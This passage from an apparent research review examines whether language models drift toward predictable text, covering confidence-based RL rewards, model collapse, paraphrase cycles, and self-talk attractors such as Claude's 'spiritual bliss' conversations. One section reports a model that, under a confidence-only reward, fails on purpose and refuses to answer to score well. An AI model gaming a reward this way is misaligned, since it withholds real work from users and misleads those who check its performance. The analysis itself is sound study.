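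The same kind of training can narrow a model that interacts with people. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning to discover users' preferences asked all eight users the same three questions in the same order, whatever they replied. Its questions had become perfectly predictable, but the users had different preferences and included a luthier, a doctor and an artist. To make their replies more predictable, the model would have had to use those replies in choosing its questions, which it did not do.

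### When confidence is the reward

Some researchers reward a model for its own confidence, because checking answers is expensive and confident answers are often right. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five such rewards by training a small Qwen3 base model (1.7 billion parameters) on about 17,000 mathematics problems.

| Reward | What earns a high score | What happened in training |
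|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The answer matches the most common of the model's attempts | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities are far from even | Slow decline |
| Probability | The whole answer has a high probability | Answers became very short |
| Token-level entropy | Average entropy at each token is low | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average surprisal of the tokens written is low | Repetition |

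On three sets of contest problems, majority voting at first matched or beat training on the true answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Tuning the settings delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and even the most stable version collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

He and colleagues explain both phases by one mechanism, which they call sharpening. With a reference penalty of strength β, a full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If β is 1 and the majority answer starts at 40%, three full updates would take it to 64%, 83% and 93%, though real updates move only part of the way. Sharpening helps on problems where the model's most probable answer is right and hurts where it is wrong. When the researchers trained on 25 problems one at a time, the most probable answer changed between right and wrong on only three, and on the other 22 training only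 made the model's existing answer more probable.

The last three rewards fail in ways we can predict with simple arithmetic. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 35% and a hundred-token answer about 0.003%, so shorter answers earn more reward. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage but favors repetition. If an answer contains 100 tokens of real work at 1 bit each, adding 300 repeated tokens at 0.01 bits each lowers the average from 1 bit to 0.26 bits.

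The trajectory-level entropy reward is the closest thing in language model training to the reward for familiar states that Berseth and colleagues gave their Tetris and Doom agents. It equals minus the average surprisal of the model's own text, and it scores the text as a whole, so the model can be rewarded for an early token that leads to predictable tokens later. A model trained this way learns to steer toward text it finds easy to predict. But it learns this because researchers reward it, and in these experiments it can steer only its own writing.

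Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can also make its answers stop depending on the question. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained a small Qwen model this way on ten-option questions, which it answered with a single letter. The model mostly settled on the same letter for every question. Under one form of the reward, slowly increasing a bonus for exploration ended this behavior at about the bonus strength the paper's theory predicts.

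*Confidence Before Answering* (2026) studies a model that states how likely it is to be right before it answers. The researchers first trained the model to answer correctly, then trained it further with a reward only for accurate confidence. The reward rose, but the answers shrank to almost nothing. In one typical output, the model gave its chance of being right as 0.003, then said it needed more information.

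Under such a reward, a model can score well by failing on purpose. If the score were squared error, for example, a model that was right 60% of the time and reported 60% confidence would have an average error of 0.24, while one that predicted failure and then refused to answer would have almost none. The second model resembles the adviser in Hudson's example who steers a client toward the more predictable outcome. Its refusal may be a small case of active predictability seeking, because refusing makes the result of the check easy to predict. To confirm that, researchers would have to change what refusing leads to and see whether the model stops refusing. Training for correctness and confidence together, as the paper does, removes most of the incentive to fail on purpose.

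### Training a model on its own answers

Confidence rewards sharpen a model by design. It would be natural to expect the same from simply training a model on its own answers, but Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, point out that this doesn't follow. If a model samples from its exact probabilities and then trains on those samples, the expected update to its parameters is

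Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. Each answer pulls the model toward itself, and on average the pulls cancel out.

The usual procedure does sharpen the model. Sumit and colleagues had a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its answers, and repeated the cycle for five rounds. Over the first four rounds, the entropy of its answers fell by 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats per token. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test fell only slightly over all five rounds, from 57.3% to 56.7%.

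They traced most of the sharpening to training on each answer twice, which pulls the model toward the particular samples it happened to draw. The rest came from nucleus sampling with p at 0.95, which makes a choice greedy whenever one token has at least 95% of the probability. This happens more often as the model sharpens, and the share of greedy token choices rose from 73% at the start to 90% by the end. When they removed both causes, entropy stayed flat (0.292 nats at the start and 0.296 four rounds later). They ran that version only once, but the result matches the mathematical prediction and agrees with the measurements of text from base models.

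### Model collapse and the loss of rare cases

The expected update is zero, but any set of samples differs a little from the model that produced it, and over many generations these differences can add up. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model learns only from the output of the one before. Rare cases disappear first, which they call early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety.

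Suppose a model writes "tea" nine times in ten and "coffee" once in ten, and its successor learns these proportions from just 20 of its phrases. There is a 12% chance that none of the 20 contains "coffee". In that case, the successor gives "coffee" a probability of zero, and the word cannot reappear in later generations.

Larger samples slow this narrowing a great deal. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time a word takes to disappear grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original data. By the paper's bound, a word that occurred 100 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations.

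Every chain of models in the example eventually loses one of the two drinks, leaving only "tea" in 90% of chains and only "coffee" in the other 10%. Each final model has an entropy of zero, so it predicts its own output perfectly. But sampling error removes variety without favouring the more likely drink, so the original model's surprisal at that output, averaged over all the chains, is still 0.469 bits, the same as for human text.

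### The Gaussian example

The same thing happens with continuous data. Suppose the original data follow a normal distribution (a Gaussian) with a variance of 1, and each generation fits a new one to 100 samples from the last. Maximum likelihood estimates the variance as the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. The samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so for n samples the estimate is on average (n − 1)/n times the true variance. With n at 100, each generation multiplies the expected variance by 0.99. After 100 generations it is

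0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

or about 37% of the original.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias, so the expected variance stays at 1 in every generation. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in any one chain still goes to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and repeated multiplication by such factors usually shrinks a number. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original. A few chains with very large variances keep the average at 1.

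| How each generation estimates the variance | Average after 100 generations | Median chain after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (divide by 100) | 37% | about 13% |
| Corrected for bias (divide by 99) | 100% | about 36% |

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds more generally that biased estimation speeds up collapse, which is consistent with the table. Suresh and colleagues show that the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, n. Developers use enormous datasets, so sampling error alone would cause collapse very slowly.

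The distribution's mean drifts as the distribution narrows. Under maximum likelihood, the expected squared distance between the fitted mean and the true mean is about 0.63 after 100 generations, which exactly offsets the lost variance. Surprisal under a normal distribution depends on squared distance from the mean, so the final output and the original data have the same average surprisal under the original distribution, as in the tea and coffee case. But the final model's own entropy has fallen by about 1.5 bits on average.

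### What happened to real language models

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it produce a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated these steps. They then used the first model to score the later models' output.

Later models produced more text that was likely under the first model, but also more that was extremely unlikely under it, including passages the first model would never have produced. Given an article about medieval church towers, the first model continued with confused but relevant remarks about churches. By the fifth generation, the continuation was about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

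As the two small examples show, sampling error alone wouldn't make the text more likely, on average, under the first model. A more probable cause is beam search, which Shumailov and colleagues used to generate the data, because it searches for high-probability text. The very unlikely passages reflect errors that accumulated from one generation to the next. A system moving steadily toward text the first model could easily predict should produce fewer such passages.

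These chains resemble the loosest feedback loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which published output ends up in later training data. But no model in a chain is rewarded for making its successor's data easier to predict. Each model fits the text it receives, and the narrowing is a by-product of sampling, decoding and model errors.

### Keeping, mixing and filtering the data

Developers rarely throw away their old data, and this changes the result. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained successive small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous dataset, the models got steadily worse at predicting held-out stories from the original collection. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the models stayed as good or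 improved slightly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original collection, so even the "real" data here came from models.)

They also proved a version of this for linear regression. When new data replaces old, every generation adds the same amount of error. When data accumulates, the i-th generation adds only 1/i² as much as the first, because its samples are a smaller share of the dataset. After 100 generations, the total error is 100 times that of the first generation if data is replaced. If data accumulates, it is 1.63 times, and it never exceeds 1.65 times however long the process runs. If each generation instead trains on an entirely new dataset as large as the accumulated one would be, the error grows only logarithmically but still without limit, so a larger dataset isn't enough without the old data.

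Accumulation worked less well in a test with image models trained on faces. Error still rose slowly, and later models stopped generating details such as glasses.

Later papers disagree about how reassuring this is. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulation only delays collapse. *Context Collapse* describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a model as collapsed if its error keeps growing without limit, whereas the proof concerns a model whose error stops falling. A model's error could stop falling without growing indefinitely. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on too much accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone.

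Developers now deliberately mix synthetic and original text in training. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a dataset of 486 billion tokens that models produced by rephrasing existing web pages. The training runs combined synthetic text with original web text to avoid collapse. Rephrasing many different pages also starts from more variety than sampling repeatedly from one prompt.

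Filtering synthetic data can help or hurt. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which checked synthetic data gave much better results than unchecked data, and sometimes better results than a full set of human data. But a check that favours familiar examples can bring the narrowing back. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated a filter that kept samples close to a limited reference set. A measure of the data's spread fell from about 2.0 to 0.24 even when all the earlier data was kept. When new data replaced old, the smallest group in a mixed population vanished in two of three settings and nearly vanished in the third. Such a filter acts much like raters who prefer typical answers, so developers who screen synthetic text by how natural it seems could narrow the next model even if they keep every original document.

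## Models fed their own output without a task

A program can also feed a model its own text without retraining it, by putting each output into the next prompt until the model is reading almost nothing else. Passive narrowing should be most likely to appear here, because no user, file or test result interrupts the loop. Many such loops settle into an attractor, a pattern they reach from many starting points. Few experiments check whether the text also becomes easier for the model to predict.

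### Two-step cycles in paraphrasing

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The main tests started with 1,000 human-written English sentences. Each prompt contained only the latest version, so the model couldn't see earlier ones. The models soon alternated between two paraphrases, even though a short text has many possible ones. One sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate switched from "safeguard" and "dominating" to "protection" and "overpowering", then back.

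The researchers measured this with edit distance, roughly the share of characters that must change to turn one text into another. Their score is 1 minus the average distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier, so perfect alternation scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81, and the larger Llama 3 model, whose cycle was fairly weak, scored 0.60. By the same measure, a text and its direct paraphrase would typically score only 0.32.

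The instruction to reword explains much of the cycle. Suppose a sentence has three good wordings, A, B and C, and a model considers A the most probable, then B, then C. When asked to reword A, it writes B, the most likely alternative, and when asked to reword B, it goes back to A. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and asked for something different from both, the cycle grew to three steps, as this explanation predicts. Other reversible tasks, such as polishing a text or translating it back and forth, also produced two-step cycles.

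This is one of the few loop experiments that measured predictability directly. The perplexity of each version, given the previous one, fell over the rounds. For GPT-4o-mini on paragraphs, it settled at about 1.19, or 0.25 bits per token. Requiring more varied grammar in the prompt raised it only to 1.33, or 0.41 bits.

Much of the fall in surprisal may come from the procedure, though. In each round the researchers sampled ten candidates (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9) and carried forward the most probable one. Like beam search, this lowers surprisal with any model. Carrying forward a random candidate, or the least probable one, weakened the cycle. Also, after the first round the models mostly swapped synonyms, so they could copy most of each new version from the prompt, and copied words are easy to predict.

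Other attempts to break the cycle did less. Switching at random among four prompts or four models did not stop it. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Paraphrases by other models also became easier for Llama 3 8B to predict as the rounds went on, so the text was becoming more predictable to language models in general, not only to the one that wrote it.

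### How the instruction shapes a loop

In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran two loops on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, both starting from the same sentence about music connecting people. In one loop, Tacheny prompted the model to make the sentence slightly more natural while keeping its exact meaning. In the other, Tacheny prompted it to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Each loop ran for 50 steps at temperature 0.8.

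Tacheny compared the sentences by their embeddings, with similarity rescaled to match human judgements. In the rewriting loop, the average similarity between neighbouring sentences was above 0.85, and similarity to the opening sentence levelled off near 0.75. From step 21 onward, the sentences stayed in one cluster. In the negating loop, the average similarity between neighbouring sentences was below 0.5, similarity to the opening sentence was mostly below 0.2, and no cluster formed under any setting tried.

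Neither result is surprising, since the loop told to preserve meaning preserved it and the loop told to reverse meaning moved away. But changing the prompt was enough to make the attractor disappear in the same model, so finding an attractor in one loop doesn't show a general tendency of the model. The evidence is also limited to one model and one opening sentence.

Tacheny defines a third kind of loop, which moves back and forth among several clusters, but neither prompt produced it. Its absence is consistent with the paraphrasing cycles, because Wang and colleagues measured wording, and a text that alternates between two wordings of one idea would look stationary on a measure of meaning. Conversely, if a model negated its last sentence in the same stock phrasing every time, its text could keep changing in meaning while remaining easy to predict.

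### Detailed balance

A group of physicists has proposed a more general law for loops of this kind. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, treat an agent as something that moves at random among states, where a state is everything the agent keeps from one step to the next. Let π(f) be the share of time it spends in state f in the long run, and P(g|f) the chance that it moves from f to g. The agent satisfies detailed balance if, for every pair of states,

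π(f) P(g|f) = π(g) P(f|g).

Detailed balance means that moves between any two states are equally common in both directions. Suppose an agent circulates among three words, moving from A to B, B to C or C to A 90% of the time and the opposite way 10% of the time. It spends a third of its time on each word, but 30% of its moves are from A to B and only 3.3% are from B to A, so it breaks detailed balance. An agent that alternates between two wordings, as in the paraphrasing experiments, satisfies detailed balance.

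When detailed balance holds, every state has a potential V, a single number that fixes the balance of traffic:

log [P(g|f) / P(f|g)] = V(f) − V(g).

(V here includes a scaling constant.) For example, if an agent moves from X to Y 60% of the time and from Y to X 20% of the time, and otherwise stays put, it spends a quarter of its time in X and three quarters in Y. The potential of X is higher than that of Y by log 3, or 1.10, which is also the difference between −log ¼ and −log ¾. So the potential of a state is, up to an additive constant, the surprisal of finding the agent there.

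States with low potential are by definition the ones the agent visits often, for whatever reason, so its frequent visits to them don't show a pull toward low surprise. Because traffic between states is equal in both directions, an agent that has settled into its long-run pattern moves to higher potential exactly as often as to lower. Song and colleagues report that about 70% of the distinct transitions with a probability above 5% lowered the potential. Selecting likely transitions favours moves into commonly visited states, so that figure is weak evidence of a pull.

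In their main experiment, a word game, the model received a word whose letters add up to 100 (counting A as 1 through Z as 26) and had to produce another such word. In 20,000 attempts each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced five valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and GPT-5 Nano produced 645. Gemini ended up alternating between "attitude" and "discipline". In a second experiment, an agent built from several models proposed formulas to fit a dataset, and the researchers recorded about 50,000 moves among 7,484 formulas.

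To test for detailed balance, they fitted a potential to the observed moves and checked how well it explained the transitions between pairs of states. Fitting produces some correlation even in random data, so they also computed the correlation after scrambling the destinations, and the correlation expected if detailed balance held exactly.

| Task | Measured correlation | Destinations scrambled | Exact detailed balance |
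|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting formulas, several models | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100, GPT-5 Nano | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S, Qwen2.5 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Strings of random numbers, Qwen2.5 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Strings of random numbers, GPT-5 Nano | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |

Detailed balance is a good approximation for the formulas and a rougher one for the words. It fails for the random strings, which have no meaning the model can use. Song and colleagues suggest that it may also fail when an agent's states depend heavily on tools and an outside environment, as they usually do in deployed agents.

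The 2025 paper left open where the potential comes from. Song and Zhu (2026) show in *Potential emergence in LLM agents* that reward training can produce one. They trained a Qwen3.5 model to choose which of eight safety tests to run next, or which of 12 steps to take in checking a physics solution. The reward depended only on the option chosen, and training included a reference penalty. Over eight rounds, a potential explained the model's moves increasingly well, and the changes in the model's choices roughly matched the formula for the best policy under such a penalty.

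With a very weak penalty, a state's potential in the theory depends on the reward for reaching it and the best reward available from it, not on how predictable it is. Two control experiments support this reading. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.7 concentrated the model's choices but didn't make a potential fit them any better. When Song and Zhu added rewards that depended on the particular move as well as its destination, training still raised the average reward, but the final correlation fell from 0.78 to as low as 0.46. The tasks were tiny and their states were fixed in advance, so the results show one way a potential can arise but don't explain the one in the word game.

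### Two copies of Claude in conversation

In the best-known loop of this kind, two copies of a model talk to each other. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described this in the 2025 system card (a technical report released with a new model) for Claude Opus 4. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them openings such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence, then to effusive gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space to represent silence.

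Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it emerged without intentional training. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji, although only 16.5% contained any.

The system card reports that 90 to 100% of conversations turned to consciousness and related topics, and that "most" had spiritual themes at turn 30. People often apply the highest figure to the ending. For example, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum post that compares explanations, puts the share of conversations reaching the bliss state at about 100%.

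When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after some philosophy and thanks but before any mystical material. Being unable to leave therefore seems to be part of what causes the mystical ending. But about 13% of interactions also reached this pattern within 50 turns in automated safety tests, where the model had a task or role and talked to an auditor.

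Later Claude models behave differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the most common topic when two copies of a model talked to each other, based on 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The topic was consciousness for Sonnet 4 (about 72%), "performativity" for Opus 4.6 (about 46%), and uncertainty for Mythos Preview (about 50%). According to *Section 7* of the same summary, 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended with the two copies going in circles about their inability to conclude.

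All of these models were first trained to predict text. If that training alone made conversations end in a particular way, we would expect successive models' conversations to end more similarly than they do. But developers change both the pretraining data and the post-training between models, so we can't tell from this comparison which matters more.

### Other models and other endings

An informal survey from February 2026 had copies of many more models talk to each other. Each pair received the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" and one of five open-ended invitations to talk, then conversed for 30 turns. Each model's conversations ended in fairly similar ways across the five openings, but the endings differed a great deal between models. GPT-5.2 designed systems and wrote specifications. Grok 4.1 Fast escalated into strings of invented cosmic words. Other conversations ended in stillness,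 rows of symbols or mock shutdown messages. Most models had only five conversations, so the survey shows the range of endings better than it measures how often each occurs.

Changing the topic didn't help much. When the opening asked for a conversation about climbing, GPT-5.2 started normally but eventually got stuck in a loop. A system prompt that forbade its usual habits (designing systems, mathematics, code) worked for a while, but by turn 22 the copies had built a full branching decision procedure. Combining the climbing topic with the prohibition worked better. In three such runs the copies stayed on climbing, though they came to analyse falls and failures step by step, as the model normally does with software.

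Different models talking to each other produced stranger material before they settled. Grok and Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote a covenant and performed a ceremony in its honour, then drifted into the usual silence. When one copy played a human user, the conversation moved on to fantasy football, video games and recipes.

The survey also covered checkpoints from Olmo's post-training. An early checkpoint from training on example answers repeated safety-policy bullet points, then wrote longer and longer chains of postscripts. By step 6,000 of that stage, each of the five conversations was repeating two turns word for word. Preference training then made the conversations much more varied, with programming tutorials and fantasy stories whose plots advanced. Early in reinforcement learning, the copies discussed physics, gene editing and the vampire squid, but by step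 2,300 four of five conversations ended in short meditative phrases. The final models' conversations had no single typical ending, though some became long exchanges of goodbyes.

Repetition therefore rose, fell and rose again during training. Changes in what the model learned at each stage could produce this pattern, but a fixed tendency from the original prediction training wouldn't.

One reader of the survey compressed the conversation files to see how repetitive they were. The ratio of original to compressed size was 57 for Trinity Large, which often repeated itself word for word, roughly 9 to 12 for most leading commercial models talking to themselves, and 3 to 4 for pairs of different models. Models may repeat themselves less with a different partner, but the gap could also come from how the files were formatted. Compression software stores a second copy of a passage in almost no extra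 space, so a file that holds each conversation twice, perhaps once from each speaker's side, would have about double the ratio. The reader compressed whole files and reported no check for duplicates or for how many conversations each file held. One Llama file had a ratio of 1.2, far below that of ordinary English, which suggests that it was nearly empty. Ruling out file format as the explanation would require removing duplicates and comparing equal amounts of text.

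### Debates between models

Ko and Geiping (2026) ran a more controlled version in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. Two models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, one in support and one opposed. Some debates paired copies of the same model, and others paired different models. Ko and Geiping converted every reply into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, so the result reflected how a model argued more than what it was arguing about.

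When copies of the same model debated each other, different models' replies started close together and grew apart over the turns, with each model moving toward its own region. Ko and Geiping measured this separation by taking the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, then dividing it by the spread of the model's own final replies. They read any score above 1 as a sign of separate regions, and the scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

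That threshold is too low, because the score can't fall below 1. Write W_A and W_B for the average squared distance of each model's endings from their own centre, and D for the distance between the two centres. The average squared distance between the two sets of endings is then W_A + W_B + D², and the score is

(W_A + W_B + D²) / W_A = 1 + (W_B + D²) / W_A.

Two models whose endings had the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models in the study scored lower. The other checks are stronger evidence for model-specific regions. Copies given the neutral role of "discussant" still moved apart by model, so the assigned sides didn't create the pattern. Selected debates repeated with three random seeds also ended in similar places.

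Pairing different models brought their endings 23.6% closer on average, but some models moved more than others. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved from the ending it reached when talking to itself toward its partner's ending, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.266. These values probably overstate the influence. The calculation measures both the model's movement and the direction toward its partner from the model's self-talk ending on that topic. If that ending happens to be unusual, a return to normal counts partly as movement toward the partner. This effect is larger for models whose endings vary more.

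Another model scored each reply for traits such as flattery and agreement, and its scores give independent evidence that the models influenced their partners. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners began to do so too. GPT-4o mini and two other models made their partners more flattering.

### Convergence and predictability

None of the self-talk studies measured surprisal. They show that someone who knows which model is talking can often guess how the conversation will end, but not that the model finds each next word easy to predict. Suppose one model always ends by exchanging the same farewell, and another always ends by drawing nonsense words uniformly at random from a list of 1,000. Both have an attractor, but surprisal is close to zero for the first and about ten bits per word for the second. Claude's silences are probably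 closer to the first case, while Grok's invented words might be closer to the second.

Researchers could test this on any open model with a comparison like G. and Lindsey's, checking whether surprisal falls faster over a self-talk conversation than over equally long conversations by other writers. A faster fall would be good evidence of passive narrowing.

Even if self-talk becomes more predictable, that wouldn't show that the model is actively seeking predictability. In self-talk, a model's only environment is the messages written by a copy of itself. Anything that narrows its output also narrows its input, so the transcript would look much the same whether or not the model was steering toward predictable input. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could replace one copy with a scripted partner that answers farewells with varied, unfamiliar news and answers practical questions with the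 same sentence every time. A model that sought predictable input would start asking practical questions, while a model with a habit of saying goodbye would keep saying it.

### Rival explanations

The most developed alternative is that conversation amplifies traits the model already has. If each copy replies a little more warmly than the message it received, the warmth compounds. Over 30 turns, a 10% increase per turn multiplies a trait by about 17, while a 10% decrease leaves 4% of it. Small differences between models could therefore lead to very different endings. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the pattern with AI image loops, where repeated copying turns a picture into a caricature. Ko and Geiping also cite this account, and it fits well with their finding that traits spread from one model to another and with the changes across Olmo's post-training.

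In a related idea, persona drift, a model gradually loses the assistant character its developers gave it instead of exaggerating it. Ko and Geiping cite Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds of self-talk in a Llama 2 model. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who identified a direction in models' internal activity, the "Assistant Axis", along which models drift in long conversations, especially those about the model's own nature. Measuring movement along this axis during self-talk could show whether the spiritual endings are a departure from the assistant character or an extreme form of it.

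Politeness may account for many of the quieter endings. Developers train assistants to thank people, agree with them and end conversations warmly, and two assistants that can't end the conversation will answer each goodbye with another. This fits Olmo's farewells and Mythos Preview's complaints about being unable to conclude. It also fits Claude Opus 4, which stopped after about seven turns when it could. It doesn't fit GPT-5.2, which kept designing systems.

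A conversation with no outside input may run out of things to discuss. People confined together with nothing to do would probably become repetitive too. But the safety tests on Claude Opus 4 supplied a task and an auditor, and some still ended in bliss, so outside input doesn't always prevent the pattern. Adding news or tool results at fixed intervals would test how much outside input helps. Agents that have tools but no assigned task are close to such a test.

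*‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* questions whether Claude enters the state because it prefers it, partly because Claude's stated enthusiasm for such transcripts doesn't show that it steers toward them. Elsewhere in the system card, Claude favoured practical tasks such as designing a cheap water filter, but the free conversations didn't turn to such tasks. The author finds it more plausible that each turn makes the conversation simpler, more certain, more self-referential or harder to contradict. The first two changes resemble drift toward low surprise, but the post offers them as conjectures, without data.

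The survey suggested that the model falls back on base-model behaviour because long self-talk is so unlike the conversations in post-training. The repetition in Olmo's early checkpoints looks somewhat like that. However, the exact two-turn cycles appeared later in training on example answers, when the model should have been further from its base. Cao and colleagues also found that base models sampled without modification tend to drift toward text that is harder to predict. A return to base-model behaviour would therefore lead to repetition only if the temperature was low, sampling was truncated, or the context was already repetitive.

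## Tests that offer a model a familiar option and an unfamiliar one

A model talking to itself has only its own words to respond to, so researchers can learn more by giving it a choice between something familiar and something unfamiliar, particularly if the familiar option is wrong or earns a lower reward. They have run such tests with puzzles, repeated gambles and files planted where an agent would find them. Models often stay with the familiar option, but in most of these tests they could be doing so for some reason other than its predictability.

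### When the right answer is improbable text

A shift cipher replaces each letter of a message with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that a language model's accuracy at decoding would depend on the message, even though anyone who knows the shift can decode any message, because developers had trained the model to predict text. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was improbable. In one case, the right answer was a sentence about something that was "not exactly planned from the beginning", and GPT-4 produced a sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it was correct 97% of the time for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

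Common tasks were also easier than rare ones. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong with 7/5 and 31. The probability of the input text affected accuracy less than the probability of the output text did.

A good guesser would also make these errors, even though they look like a pull toward probable text. Suppose a model's imperfect decoding favours the right word over a rival by 20 to 1, but the rival is 50 times more common in that kind of sentence. The combined odds are 5 to 2 for the rival, so the best guess is wrong. If the decoding favoured the right word by 1,000 to 1, that word would have a 95% chance. If this explanation is right, the effect should shrink as models get better at the task, even if what they favour stays the same.

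In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found partial support for this in o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did almost equally well on common and rare tasks until the researchers made them harder, for example by having it sort words that all began with the letter i.

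The model also tended to write more reasoning when the answer was improbable. On acronyms, it was almost always right whether it used the first letter of each word or the second, which people rarely use, but using the second took far more reasoning. So improbable answers were harder for it, though it often got them right with more reasoning. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors could arise while the model writes, or while it chooses between lines of reasoning and favours the one with the more plausible answer.

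No one seems to have published a retest of the ciphers on later models. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a related task, counting letters, on which GPT-4 once answered 30 when the right answer was 29, a less common number. Six recent models were right 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of it, and two Claude models made no mistakes either way. The test didn't vary how common the right number was, so it can't show whether the old bias survives, but the results leave little room for it on a task this easy.

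Models also grade text, and developers use their grades in training. Wataoka and colleagues found in 2024 that model judges overrate text they find predictable. Zhang and colleagues found a similar bias in human raters, which would have the same effect on training. But a judge's score doesn't usually affect what the judge reads next, so the models' bias isn't evidence that they act to make their future input predictable.

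### Sticking with one of two equal options

In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs it doesn't know. It can exploit the option that has had the best results so far or explore the others in case one is better. The agent gets feedback from the environment after each choice, so bandit problems resemble a language model agent's situation more closely than ciphers do.

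Models mostly explored poorly in early tests. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-4 five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the rest 40%. In more than 60% of 500-round runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 pressed the best button only a handful of times and then never again. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's record and room to reason. Some other combinations pressed all the buttons about equally often and never settled on one, which a general pull toward predictable behaviour wouldn't cause.

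In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) had models choose between two buttons whose payoffs both averaged 100 points, with a standard deviation of 10, so reward gave the models no reason to prefer either. Mixtral-8x7B and DBRX soon committed to one button anyway. Raising Mixtral's temperature made little difference until the model stopped giving valid answers. In one run, Mixtral's written reasoning gradually determined its choice at an early step, but by step 17 it chose the same button whatever it wrote.

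Rahn and colleagues could undo the commitment by changing the model's internal activity. They recorded that activity just before each choice and averaged it into a single direction, giving more weight to moments when the model was undecided. When they added this direction to the model's activity, its choices became more varied, and references to variance and uncertainty began to appear in its reasoning. Adding a shuffled version of the same numbers had no effect. The model therefore seems to represent how uncertain it is about what to do and to commit when that uncertainty gets low, which it could do without preferring predictable results.

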